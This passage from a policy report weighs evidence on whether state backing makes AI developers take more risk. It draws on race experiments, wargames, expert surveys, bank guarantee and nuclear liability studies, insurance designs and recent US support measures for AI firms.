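The evidence on falling behind is less secure than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player who was further ahead was less likely to choose Unsafe (coefficient −0.296 per step, p = 0.048). The odds of choosing Unsafe were therefore about a third higher for a player one step behind than for a player who was level. But if the regression leaves out each player's opening move, the coefficient shrinks to −0.238 and is no longer significant (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the coefficients add up to roughly +0.2 per step, so those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose Unsafe again. This may be because Unsafe moves put players in the lead, so the leaders include many people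 who favoured Unsafe all along.

None of these figures shows that one player's move caused the other's. Each choice depended on the whole history of the race, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn that the coefficients are only associations.

### What a guarantee might change

Even with that caution, the results count against the simplest account of moral hazard, in which a developer's risk-taking rises steadily as its losses shrink. Reducing the maximum risk by a third made no detectable difference, and reducing it by eight-ninths made at most a modest one. Players' choices depended more on what their rivals had just done. If companies behave similarly, a government that emboldens one developer could also make the others less careful, even without guaranteeing them, because they would copy its shortcuts.

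The game had no government, however, and nobody promised to help a player after a setback, so the experiment cannot show whether people would trust such a promise or take advantage of it. Every group also had a rival and a prize, so it cannot show how much less risk people would take without a race.

The stakes were small too. Players received £2 for taking part and could earn a bonus of at most £5, whereas a developer's managers may be risking their company. An Unsafe choice could make the rival lose points and the prize, but only the player who made it risked a setback. The experiment therefore omits the danger to the public that makes AI accidents a concern for governments.

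The setback rule may have encouraged the risk-taking the researchers were studying. A player who took risks and still lost the race faced no penalty for them, so players who expected to lose had little reason to be careful. Real developers lack this protection, because a company in third place can also release a model that causes a disaster.

### Games in which people play governments

Simulation exercises can include the governments that the race experiment left out, but they lack most of the experiment's control over conditions. Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game about a race to advanced AI. Teams represent governments, such as the United States and China, and companies, such as Google, Microsoft and Baidu. The game began in 2018 as free-form role play, and its designers gave it a fixed structure at a workshop in Oxford in 2019. Companies and governments are separate players, so a company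 can pursue interests that differ from its government's.

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes one session in Paris, played by twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. A government took the provocative step in this session, whereas an analogy with alliances might suggest that a reckless company would drag its government into a confrontation.

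In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the American president on security. The players must recommend a response to a crisis involving advanced AI.

Girven, a member of the RAND team, says the team had run 52 two-hour sessions by October 2025, using nine scenarios and totaling more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players a session. RAND now says on its page *"Day After" AGI Games* that it has run hundreds of simulations.

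RAND has also used the format in Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet in an invented crisis, so the people making the choices had experience of government.

Industry leaders have joined some of RAND's games, but the central roles are government officials. The games are therefore better suited to exploring how a government might treat a developer in an emergency than to showing whether years of state backing would have led that developer to take more risks beforehand.

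*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports one result that bears on how governments treat developers. In its Two Moonshots scenario, players who believed that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted the American government to respond more aggressively, which would have required officials to bypass their usual procedures. Players' recommendations also depended on how much time they thought they had.

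Governments often back a national champion because they believe in a first-mover advantage. If serving officials reason as these players did, that belief may also lead them to skip the reviews that would keep the developer they support careful. But an aggressive response could equally mean taking control of the developer, so the result is consistent with either leniency or coercion.

These games can reveal possibilities that planners have overlooked, but they cannot show how often something would happen. The designers choose the crisis, so every run of RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario includes a robot insurgency, however unlikely one may be. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a separate report with the same main title, summarises four runs of this scenario. If players had taken over a developer in three of them, it would not follow that a real government would do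 so three times in four.

The course of a game also depends on its moderator. In the Paris session, the moderator judged that China would react to the export ban by invading Taiwan, and a different moderator might have ruled otherwise. None of these exercises compared matched games with and without state backing, so one cannot attribute the players' behavior to the backing.

### What experts expect from competition

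Expert surveys draw on wider knowledge of AI than laboratory games do, but they record opinions rather than behaviour. Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

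One of the 24 risks in the survey was "competitive dynamics", which the researchers defined as AI developers or states racing for economic or strategic advantage in ways that make unsafe releases more likely. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years.

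Experts rated the severity of competitive dynamics at 3.49 out of 5 on average, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with cyberattacks and weapons. They put the chance of competitive dynamics causing a catastrophe at 16.6% if companies and governments carried on as they were, and at 7% if both made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

That was one of the largest drops in the study, and it may mean experts think governments could do a lot about racing. But the researchers didn't define those efforts, so each expert may have imagined different policies. They also note that the highest ratings had the most room to fall.

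Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know well, and 68 of the 272 claimed expertise in competitive dynamics. These specialists may be unusually worried about it. When the whole panel chose its three greatest concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics was not among the top five, and weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%. Saeri and colleagues also caution that domain experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do.

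For almost every risk, the panel placed the greatest responsibility on developers of general-purpose AI and on governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies). It judged users and the wider public most exposed to harm but gave them much less responsibility for preventing it. Several experts argued that developers should be accountable for harm because they make the early design choices that affect everyone who later uses a model.

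Saeri and colleagues call this separation between those who create the danger and those who suffer it moral hazard. One panellist, explaining why developers spend too little on safety, pointed to "privatized profits but socialized harms". This use of "moral hazard" is broader than the insurance example implies, because it includes harm that the public would bear even without state backing. The survey did not ask whether contracts, loans or the hope of a rescue would make companies less careful, so its ratings cannot show how much state backing adds to the danger.

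The panel's comments suggest a way state backing could make matters worse. One expert wrote that racing leads developers to lobby for deregulation. The researchers likewise worry that competition could weaken both groups the panel held most responsible, since it puts cautious developers at a disadvantage and gives developers a reason to press governments for looser rules. Officials who already have reason to be lenient with a developer they back may find that pressure harder to resist.

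Another panellist was more hopeful about what developers could do for themselves, and proposed that they form a jointly owned insurance company, which would set minimum safety standards and let them police one another. The government would play a small part, such as helping competitors and insurers share incident reports. Unlike with a state guarantee, the developers' own money would pay for a member's accident, so each would have a reason to check on the others.

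### Public attitudes

Voters' opinions could affect whether companies believe a government's promise not to rescue them. Leicht thinks a bailout of OpenAI is unlikely, partly because the public dislikes AI, but people can dislike AI in general without opposing a particular rescue.

The Tech Oversight Project's *National Tracking Poll #2512120* (2026), published by a campaign group, covers a related question. In December 2025, pollsters asked 1,800 registered American voters how much they trusted the Trump administration "to regulate AI in a way that protects the public". Of these voters, 15% answered a great deal, 21% a fair amount, 16% not a lot and 39% not at all, while 9% were unsure.

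Because the question named the administration, some respondents may have been judging the president more than AI policy. Their answers also do not show what they would want if a large developer were about to fail. Someone who does not trust the administration to regulate AI might oppose a publicly funded rescue, or might still want one if the failure threatened their job or pension.

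## Evidence from other industries that states protected

Governments often protect companies that are already in trouble. If those companies then turn out to be riskier than others, the cause could be either the protection or the earlier trouble. A convincing study therefore needs a case in which protection began, ended or varied for reasons unrelated to the companies' riskiness. One such case arose in 2001, when the European Union forced Germany to stop guaranteeing the debts of its savings banks.

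### German savings banks lose their guarantee

Germany's savings banks belong to local governments and lend mainly to households and small firms. Each serves its own district, so they do not compete with one another. Before 2001, the government's obligations to them were so broad that a savings bank could not technically become insolvent. Commercial banks complained that this was unfair, and the EU took the matter to court. The decision of 17 July 2001 ended these obligations in stages. Existing debts remained guaranteed, as did new debts taken on until July 2005 if they matured before the end of 2015.

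*The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking* treats this decision as a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that changes conditions for some firms but not others. No banking crisis prompted the decision, and the savings banks were too small to expect a rescue on size alone. The researchers examined the business customers of 452 savings banks from 1996 to 2006 and scored each customer's financial health using five ratios from its accounts. In the 2012 working-paper version, the average score rose by 7.7% after the decision, meaning borrowers became safer. The average loan shrank by 17.5%, and the margin customers paid over the risk-free interest rate rose by 0.88 percentage points.

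Another version of *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking* gives a different interest figure, 46 basis points, but its other two figures are almost the same.

After the decision, savings banks that had lent to riskier customers changed more than the rest. Their customers' average score rose by 0.29, compared with 0.08 at the safer savings banks. A general trend in the economy is therefore a less likely explanation, because it should have affected both groups.

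The researchers also compared the savings banks with 877 other German banks that never had the guarantee. They lacked customer records for these banks, so they measured how well each bank's capital and profits protected it from insolvency. On a logarithmic scale where higher means safer, the savings banks rose from 3.18 to 3.68, while the others fell from 4.26 to 3.62.

More than half of the savings banks' relative improvement therefore came from the other banks getting worse. The German recession of 2002 and 2003 may have hurt those banks more. Some of the customers that savings banks turned away may also have gone to competitors, whose lending grew in these years. In that case, the reform moved part of the risk to other banks, and those banks are a poor guide to what would have happened without the reform. The researchers could not formally test whether the two groups had followed the same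 trend before 2001, because each value of the insolvency measure requires several years of data.

*Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline* examines the same reform and reaches the opposite conclusion, that savings banks took more risk after losing the guarantee. It traces the change to the Landesbanken, the regional wholesale banks that savings banks partly own. When the Landesbanken lost their own guarantee, their credit ratings and franchise value fell and their funding costs rose, according to research by Christa Hainz of the ifo Institute, a German economic research body. *Abolishing Public Guarantees* argues that they passed the higher costs on to the savings banks, which then had less future profit to protect and so less reason to be careful.

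Both accounts make sense in theory, because the guarantee had made creditors less watchful and the banks more valuable. Bond prices do not settle the matter. Around the time of the decision, the extra yield on savings-bank bonds rose from 45 to 51 basis points while the yield on other banks' bonds hardly changed. Investors may have worried about the savings banks' own lending or their ties to the weakened Landesbanken.

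The customer records are good evidence that savings banks became choosier about borrowers. It is less certain that the guarantee had made the banks riskier overall.

### Banks that expected a rescue

Many companies have no written guarantee and can only guess whether anyone would rescue them. Dam and Koetter (2012), in *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, estimated the effect of such guesses at German banks between 1995 and 2006. When a bank got into serious trouble, its banking association injected capital or arranged a merger with a healthier bank. About 8% of banks were in distress in an average year, and roughly three-quarters of those received capital.

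Dam and Koetter first estimated how likely a distressed bank was to receive capital. Rescues were less common around state elections and more common in states with a record of rescuing banks. They used these patterns to predict every bank's chance of rescue, including healthy banks, and then tested whether banks with a higher chance of rescue got into distress more often. They were comparing banks with similar finances in places where a rescue was more or less likely.

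An increase of two standard deviations in the expected chance of rescue raised the probability of bank distress from 6.6% to 9.4%. An earlier version of the paper, *Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard* (2011), gave a slightly larger effect, from 6.2% to 9.9%. In that version, the expected chance of rescue rose from about 38% to about 89%, so a very large change in protection made distress roughly 60% more likely.

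This conclusion holds only if the regional factors affected rescues without affecting risk in some other way. One of those factors is the association a bank belonged to, and many associations also audited their members. A lax association might have rescued more banks and also let more of them get into trouble. But leaving out differences between associations makes the estimate only a little smaller.

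A bigger worry is that the data count a bank as distressed only if it received capital or disappeared in a rescue merger. An association that was quick to help would therefore have more rescues and more recorded distress, even if its members were no more reckless than other banks. Dam and Koetter partly answer this with other measures. Banks that were more likely to be rescued also had more bad loans and more exposure to changes in interest rates, although they did not hold less core capital.

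The money for these rescues came from insurance funds run by the banks' own associations, and the data included no government bailouts. Moral hazard can therefore arise without government backing. Public ownership did not explain the result either, since the estimate grew when Dam and Koetter left out the publicly owned savings banks. Most of the effect came from cooperative banks, which belong to their members.

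### Competitors of protected banks

Gropp and colleagues asked whether protecting one bank changes the behaviour of its competitors. They used 2003 data on more than 5,000 banks in 30 countries, and estimated each bank's chance of rescue from the rating agency Fitch's assessments of how likely outside support was. They treated a bank with the top rating as certain to be rescued, one with the middle rating as having an even chance, and one with the bottom rating as having none. For each bank, they added up the market shares of its competitors, weighting each share by that competitor's chance of rescue.

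When this protected share of the market rose by 10 percentage points, problem loans at a bank facing those competitors rose by 0.56 percentage points as a share of its assets, about a fifth of the 2.82% average. The estimate falls to 0.42 points after adjusting for the type of bank. But a bank's own chance of rescue had no detectable effect on its problem loans, and in the simplest comparison banks with a better chance held more capital. In the published version, Gropp and colleagues report no evidence that guarantees made protected banks riskier, except where the state owned the bank outright.

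The protected share of the market varies mostly between countries, and in Germany and the United States it hardly differs from one bank to the next. The main result therefore rests largely on comparing 30 countries in a single year. This weakens the evidence, because countries that protect their banks may have riskier lending for other reasons. For instance, a government might have promised support because its banking system was already weak.

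If the guarantee did make the savings banks riskier, public ownership reconciles that finding with this result. The savings banks belonged to local governments, so they fall under the exception that Gropp and colleagues found. Private shareholders in a protected bank gain from the cheaper funding and would lose that gain if the bank failed. Perhaps a town council that owns a savings bank cares less about losing that gain, or more about lending to local firms.

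The conflict with Dam and Koetter may come from how protection was measured. It cannot come from ownership, because their result came mainly from private cooperative banks. Gropp and colleagues gave unrated private banks a zero chance of rescue, reasoning that a bank too unimportant to rate was too unimportant to save. But Germany had more than 1,000 cooperative banks, many of them extremely small, and Dam and Koetter's evidence suggests that such banks usually did receive help. If so, the international data would have counted many protected banks as unprotected, which would hide some of the moral hazard among protected banks.

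The German reform fits less well with Hakenes and Schnabel's theory that protecting one bank pushes its competitors towards risk. If the theory is right, ending the savings banks' protection should have made other German banks safer, but they became riskier. The recession may have outweighed the effect, or customers rejected by the savings banks may have reversed it by borrowing from the other banks.

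### Worker deaths at politically connected companies

A bad loan mostly costs money, and the lender bears much of the loss, whereas unsafe working conditions can kill employees. In *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, Fisman and Wang (2015) studied 1,332 worker deaths from 2008 to 2013 at listed Chinese companies in dangerous industries such as mining, chemicals, metals and construction. They counted a company as politically connected if one of its most senior executives had been mayor or vice-mayor of the city where it was based, or had held an equal or higher post in provincial or central government.

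Connected companies had 0.084 deaths a year per 1,000 employees, compared with 0.024 at unconnected companies. After adjusting for other differences between the companies, Fisman and Wang estimated that the death rate was two to three times as high at connected companies. In an earlier draft (2013), they estimated that it was five times as high, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on the sample and method.

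Some companies gained or lost a connected executive during these years, which let Fisman and Wang compare the same company with and without one. The pattern held there too, so fixed differences between companies, such as one mine having more dangerous rock than another, cannot explain it. Other changes at the time of the appointment still might. For example, a company might hire a former mayor just as it begins a hazardous project that needs many permits, and the project might then cause the deaths. Fisman and Wang looked for evidence of several other explanations, including that connected companies hid fewer of their deaths, and found little.

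The way officials treated the companies suggests how connections might lead to deaths. In years without a fatal accident, Fisman and Wang found no public report of a major safety violation at a connected company, while the rate at comparable unconnected companies was just under 5%. In years with a fatal accident, the two groups had the same rate. These reports came from newspapers, whose editors may have been reluctant to offend a powerful company. But connected companies also paid pollution fines less often, and those records came from a non-profit that collects reports of environmental violations from the media and government.

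Connections seem to have stopped protecting companies after a fatal accident. Over the next 30 trading days, the share prices of connected companies fell by up to 9% relative to those of unconnected ones. The connected companies lost their extra profits over the following year and became less likely to employ a connected executive.

This evidence gives reason to doubt that a developer will be careful just because an accident would cost it the state's support. The connected companies had valuable support to lose and still had more deaths. Part of the support's value was that it let them save money on safety, and they would have lost that saving by taking the precautions. A government contract does not have this problem, since a developer can collect the payments and still test its models thoroughly.

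Fisman and Wang also found a possible remedy. From 2005, Chinese provinces began to adopt "no safety, no promotion" rules at different times, which made officials' careers depend on meeting safety targets. In mid-2014, 11 of the 31 provinces still had no such rule. Death rates fell after the rules took effect, mainly at connected companies. However, provinces that depended more on coal were more likely to adopt the rules, so adoption was not random. Connected companies paid fewer pollution fines after the change, and Fisman and Wang suggest that officials who could no longer overlook safety did the companies other favours instead.

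These deaths resemble AI accidents more closely than bad loans do. The people at risk do not set the company's precautions and cannot easily check them. Precautions cost money every day, but accidents are rare enough that a company may skip precautions for years without consequence. Most importantly, the government could protect a company it favoured without spending money, by not inspecting it. This form of protection is also the most likely to affect how a frontier developer tests its models.

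The parallel is weaker in other ways. A former mayor in the boardroom is a personal tie, whereas state backing for an AI developer is often public policy, which journalists and legislators can examine. The accidents were also common enough to count, and they mostly harmed the company's own workers, but a very capable model could harm people in countries that had no part in supervising it.

### Nuclear liability in layers

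The United States has protected its nuclear power industry by law since 1957. The Price-Anderson Act requires the operator of a commercial nuclear reactor to carry insurance against harm to the public, and in return limits how much the industry must pay for a single accident. The amounts below date from adjustments in 2023 and 2024.

| Layer | Amount for one accident | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | $500 million per site | Insurers, in return for premiums from the operator |
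| Shared industry payments | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or roughly $15 billion from about 95 reactors, plus up to 5% for legal costs | Every reactor operator, wherever the accident happened |
| Harm above both layers | No fixed amount | Nobody automatically; Congress has undertaken to consider further compensation |

Operators pay the second layer only after an accident, and no more than about $25 million per reactor in any year, so paying the full amount would take about seven years. The two layers together total about $16 billion.

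Government money played a larger part at the start. The original Act had private insurers cover the first $60 million and the government the next $500 million. From 1975, as the industry grew large enough to cover the risk itself, Congress gradually replaced the government's layer with the payments from operators. This could be a model for AI, with the state helping a young industry and then withdrawing, although the whole process took a quarter of a century.

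Critics say the Price-Anderson Act's cap on liability for nuclear accidents makes reactors less safe, because an operator need not pay for harm above the limit. A federal district court accepted a version of this argument in the 1970s and held that the Act encouraged irresponsibility. The Supreme Court disagreed in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). It reasoned that the cap did not weaken the licensing process, and that a utility would itself suffer enormous losses in a serious accident.

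An operator whose reactor melts down loses a plant worth billions of dollars, and the liability cap does not limit that loss. But the plant's value does not depend on how many people live downwind. Beyond a certain size, a worse accident costs the operator nothing more, as with any company that cannot pay the damages it owes. The cap therefore adds little to the problem if the operator could not have paid anyway, and more if the operator belongs to a large company with other assets.

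The second layer gives an operator almost no direct reason to take care at its own plant, because the operator pays about 1% of the total whether the accident is its own or somebody else's. The layer does give all operators a reason to care about the worst-run plant in the country, and they have had an organisation for inspecting one another's plants since 1979, the year of the accident at Three Mile Island. It is hard to tell how much of that effort comes from the shared payments and how much from fear that another accident would end public support for nuclear power.

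There is no good comparison group either. The Act has covered American commercial reactors almost since the industry began, so there are no similar American reactors with unlimited liability to compare them with. Other countries differ in their reactors, regulators and utilities as well as in their liability rules. The nuclear case shows how to divide a loss, but it doesn't provide a measurement of moral hazard as the banking evidence does.

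### Insurance for AI developers

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurance could make frontier AI safer if insurers prevent more harm than the cover encourages. They might do so by inspecting developers, refusing cover to careless ones, paying for safety research or charging according to risk. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the answer, though he says it did not fund the research.

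We can test the main designs on the earlier example, which uses invented numbers. The developer has assets worth 20 and is competing for a prize of 10, and an accident would do harm worth 200. A deductible is the part of a loss that the customer pays before the insurer pays anything.

| Arrangement | Speed chosen | Accident risk |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 0.50 | 5.0% |
| Fixed premium, deductible of 10 | 1.00 | 20.0% |
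| Fixed premium, deductible of 20 | 0.50 | 5.0% |
| Premium that follows risk, deductible of 20 | 0.05 | 0.05% |
| The same, but the insurer thinks accidents are a quarter as likely as they are | 0.15 | 0.5% |
| Deductible of 20, premium that follows risk up to a loss of 100, free state cover above that | 0.10 | 0.2% |
| The same, but with free state cover above 40 | 0.25 | 1.3% |

A deductible can stop insurance from making a developer more reckless, but it cannot make an undercapitalised developer careful enough. The developer cannot pay a deductible larger than its assets, and those assets were already at stake without insurance. In the table, the largest possible deductible brings the risk back to 5%, the level without insurance, though victims would be better off because the insurer would pay the other 180.

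Premiums that rise with risk have a much larger effect. The developer pays for the danger before any accident, in amounts it can afford, so harm that exceeds its assets now affects its decisions. At a speed of 0.05, the premium is 0.09. If the developer went back to 0.5, the premium would be 9, nearly as much as the prize.

A developer would not buy this insurance voluntarily, because it lowers the developer's expected gain from 4 to 3.1, mainly because going slowly cuts its chance of winning from 50% to 32%. Trout therefore favours requiring developers by law to insure against catastrophes, and leaving routine harms to the ordinary market. But a government that backs a national champion wants it to win, and would probably object to premiums that slowed it down this much.

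German savings banks paid into regional support funds that could rescue a member in trouble, and at first their contributions did not depend on risk. In December 2003 the funds announced that they would charge riskier banks more and gain stronger powers to intervene. *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking* reports that the savings banks' customers became safer still in 2004–2006. The banks may still have been adjusting to the loss of their state guarantee, so it is hard to say how much of this came from the new contributions.

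Insurers usually set premiums from a long record of claims, and no such record exists for catastrophes caused by AI. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, describes the likelihood and severity of AI risks as too uncertain to calculate. Insurers have begun to test policies for losses from chatbots' false statements, where the victims and costs are easier to identify, but they can learn little from those claims about how likely or large the losses would be from a model that helps someone attack a power grid.

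Judging by the table, a premium can be useful even if it is far too low. Even an insurer that thinks accidents are a quarter as likely as they really are cuts the risk from 5% to about 0.5%. This works only because the insurer in the example can see how fast the developer is going and charges more for speed. If it cannot tell a careful developer from a reckless one, it has to charge both the same, and the benefit disappears. For AI, knowing which precautions work may therefore matter more than knowing exactly how likely a disaster is.

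An insurer can also go bankrupt, so it has little reason to charge for harm beyond what it could pay. If the insurer in the example could cover only the first 80 above the deductible, a self-interested insurer would charge only for those 80. The developer would then choose a speed of 0.10, and its accident risk would be four times as high as with full cover, though still far below 5%. Victims would receive nothing for the remaining half of the harm. Competition can make matters worse. Trout notes that critics of regulation by insurance have found cases of insurers charging too little to win customers, and of insurers encouraging box-ticking instead of real precautions.

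He proposes a single specialised insurer for a few major developers, ideally a mutual one, owned jointly by those developers. He would also bar a developer from meeting the requirement through an insurer that it alone owns. A single insurer would have no competitor to undercut it, and its owners would have a reason to watch one another, much as one of the risk experts in the survey by Saeri and colleagues hoped.

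The German evidence makes mutual ownership look less reassuring. Dam and Koetter studied rescues by funds that belonged to associations of banks, and banks that expected help still took more risk. Supervisors reduced this effect by fining banks or managers, but warnings made no measurable difference. Removing managers or limiting their powers helped when the researchers measured risk by distress, but not on their other measures. A mutual insurer for AI would probably need the power to penalize members before an accident, and members might be reluctant to grant it.

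If only three frontier developers shared losses equally, each would pay a third of the cost of its own accident, compared with about 1% for an American reactor operator, and so would have much more reason to take care. But to match the $15 billion in the second nuclear layer, each would have to stand ready to pay $5 billion. If the developers use similar methods, one flaw might also cause accidents at all of them in the same month, when none could help the others.

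The government could act as a backstop by covering losses above a threshold, as it did for nuclear power until the operators took over that role. Unlike the loan backstop that OpenAI's finance chief raised, this would pay accident victims rather than lenders. Tran notes that states sometimes act as the last reinsurer when a catastrophe exceeds what private insurers will cover. She also asks why the public should underwrite private technological risk when the public benefit is less clear than with vaccines or renewable energy.

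The threshold determines how much the backstop weakens the developer's incentives. In the table, free state cover above 100 leads to an accident risk of 0.2%, and free cover above 40 leads to 1.3%. Both are much safer than no insurance, because the developer still pays for risk in the lower layers, but more dangerous than making it pay for the whole loss. The government could remove some of that added risk by charging for its layer according to risk, although it would face the same shortage of data as private insurers. It would also face pressure from the developer to lower the threshold, especially if the government regarded that developer as a national champion.

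A formal backstop might still be better than none. After a disaster the government would probably help the victims anyway, and a scheme agreed in advance would let it demand inspections and premiums in return. Ideally the scheme would pay victims without rescuing shareholders, so that the developer could still lose everything it owned.

### Carrying the evidence over to AI

The German savings banks could become more cautious with little risk of losing their place in the market. As a group they gave up only about one percentage point of the business loan market, and each kept its own district. A frontier developer that slowed down as much might lose its lead for good. Removing a guarantee could therefore change a developer's behaviour less than it changed the savings banks' lending, because the developer would still be under pressure from rivals to move fast.

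Frontier developers are privately owned and hope for large future profits, so they are more like the protected private banks in the international data than like a municipal savings bank. That is some reason to expect a champion's competitors to take the extra risk. But even if a champion squeezed its competitors' profits as protected banks do, a competitor with patient investors could accept thin profits for years without taking more risk.

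The Chinese evidence takes fewer assumptions to apply to AI, since any government can be slow to inspect a company it wants to succeed. The effect might be smaller in the United States than in China, because courts, state governments and newspapers could expose a developer that federal officials chose to leave alone. The promotion rules would be hard to copy, however. An official can aim for fewer deaths at a chemical plant, but an AI developer may be extremely careless for years before anyone outside the company is hurt. Officials would have to answer for something they could observe sooner, such as whether inspections took place and whether the developer fixed the problems they found.

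None of these effect sizes can be applied to AI developers. Dam and Koetter studied more than 3,500 banks, and Fisman and Wang studied over 1,300 deaths, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models and no state has yet had to decide whether to save one after a catastrophe. A regulator could still record near-misses, such as a model getting past its safeguards without doing harm, and check whether they become more common at a developer after the government starts to support it.

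## What governments have given AI developers and which losses it covers

An American AI developer has to guess which of its debts the government would cover, whereas a German savings bank knew which of its debts the state guaranteed. The developer has to guess because most federal support for the industry is help with sales, and officials have made some of it sound more generous than its terms are. The table lists the main American measures, including two that were only proposed. Intel makes chips and does not train frontier models, but CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that President Trump defended the government's stake in Intel when TIME asked him about owning part of OpenAI and Anthropic.

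| Support | Recipient | Date | Amount | Main conditions | Gain enlarged or loss covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contracts | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI | June–July 2025 | Up to $200 million each | Developer builds prototypes | More revenue |
| Federal shareholding | Intel | August 2025 | $8.9 billion for about 9.9% | State may buy 5% more if Intel gives up control of its factories | Cash, and perhaps a hope of later help |
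| Executive order against state AI laws | All AI developers | December 2025 | None | Courts or Congress must remove the laws | Lower cost of domestic regulation |
| Export programme | 33 consortia | November 2026 | None fixed | American-led group offering a complete package | More foreign sales, perhaps faster licences |
| Export finance | Foreign buyers and their lenders | Case by case | None fixed | Each agency applies its own lending standards | Loss if a buyer does not pay |
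| Exemption from new chip licences | Companies with American headquarters | November 2026 | None | Company reports to Commerce | Easier expansion abroad |
| Proposed federal shareholding | OpenAI | July 2026 | 5%, then worth about $43 billion | Probably needs an act of Congress | Perhaps a hope of rescue |
| Proposed limit on liability | Frontier developers in Illinois | 2026 | None | Developer publishes safety reports and is not reckless | Damages after a catastrophe |

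### Defence contracts

In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI to prototype AI tools for national security. Early in 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified networks, around the time the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

The risk of losing these contracts probably gives a developer little extra reason to be careful, because the contracts are worth far less than the companies that hold them. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in November 2026. That is more than 6,000 times the contract's ceiling. In the worked illustration, the contracts that cancelled out a 40% guarantee were worth 40% of what the developer would lose in an accident. If OpenAI stood to lose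 its whole value, its contracts would have to bring it profits worth $500 billion to cancel out the same guarantee. Military work may also lead to other orders or useful data, and those benefits are harder to price.

### The export programme and the "national champions"

The Commerce Department set out the terms of its export programme in a notice in the Federal Register (2026). Each consortium must offer foreign buyers a package with five layers: chips and related hardware, data systems, AI models, security, and applications. The lead company must be American, and Americans must normally own at least 51% of the company behind the AI model. A developer that moved its headquarters abroad could therefore no longer lead a consortium.

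Officials provide the promised introductions, licence priority and finance referrals only when they judge that doing so serves the national interest. Under the Federal Register notice, the Commerce Department does not guarantee a licence, finance or any particular form of advocacy. It can also support a competing bid for the same sale.

The U.S. Department of Commerce has been less careful when advertising the programme. In the notice, it offers "priority routing" for referrals to agencies that apply their own lending standards. Its *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026) describes this as "facilitated access" to federal financing tools, and the programme's website tells companies that chosen consortia "receive priority access to federal financing". A lender who read only the website might think the government had promised more than it has, and an implicit guarantee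 can begin that way.

Commerce received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026), and chose its first 33 consortia on 16 November. It set no limit on the number of consortia and promised to accept every proposal it found to be in the national interest. Because support is spread this widely, no single developer gains much advantage over its American rivals, and several consortia may offer competing packages to the same buyer.

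It is less clear who the "national champions" are. *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’* (Stan, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, would announce the list, possibly within a week. Commerce chose its 33 consortia the day after the Journal's story, but these do not appear to be the champions. Three days later, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) still described the champions as companies that the government was reportedly about to name.

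The export notice uses a similar term, "National Champion Enterprises," for foreign companies that Commerce may allow to supply the main hardware or the AI models in packages for their home countries. OpenAI and Anthropic, as American companies, could not qualify. The national champions described in the Journal would therefore need separate terms of support. Without them, lenders would know from the title that a company matters to the government but not what the government would do for it.

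The programme's conditions do little to make developers test their models more carefully. Commerce considers compliance with the programme's rules, the aims of the president's executive order, national security and cybersecurity when it chooses consortia. Applicants must explain how they will secure their software and protect privacy, but they need not show that they have tested a model for dangerous abilities. Officials could still ask about such tests, because the notice includes "other risk-mitigation considerations" under national security.

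The notice also contains no provision that a consortium would lose its place after a serious accident. Officials could still withdraw their help, because each benefit depends on their view of the national interest. A developer deciding how much to spend on safety would have to guess whether officials would do so.

### Export finance and chip licences

Applicants to the export programme may ask for loans, loan guarantees, equity investments and political risk insurance, which pays for certain losses caused by a foreign government, such as the seizure of a data centre. This support would have to come from agencies such as the Export-Import Bank (EXIM), the government's export-credit agency, because the programme itself provides none. EXIM's programme for AI is called ExportAI.

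Export guarantees cover a narrow kind of loss. Suppose a foreign company borrows $100 million from a bank to buy an American AI package, and EXIM guarantees the loan. The American seller gets its money at the start, and if the buyer later defaults, EXIM repays the bank. The seller and the bank therefore have less reason to check whether the buyer can afford the package, so EXIM has to check instead. The guarantee doesn't cover losses that arise because the AI model harms someone or the American developer runs out of money.

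The government can also favour American companies without spending anything. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that chips will reach forbidden users. The new requirement does not apply to chips for a company that has its headquarters in the United States and meets certain reporting rules. An American cloud provider building a data centre in Malaysia can therefore avoid a licence that its Malaysian competitor needs.

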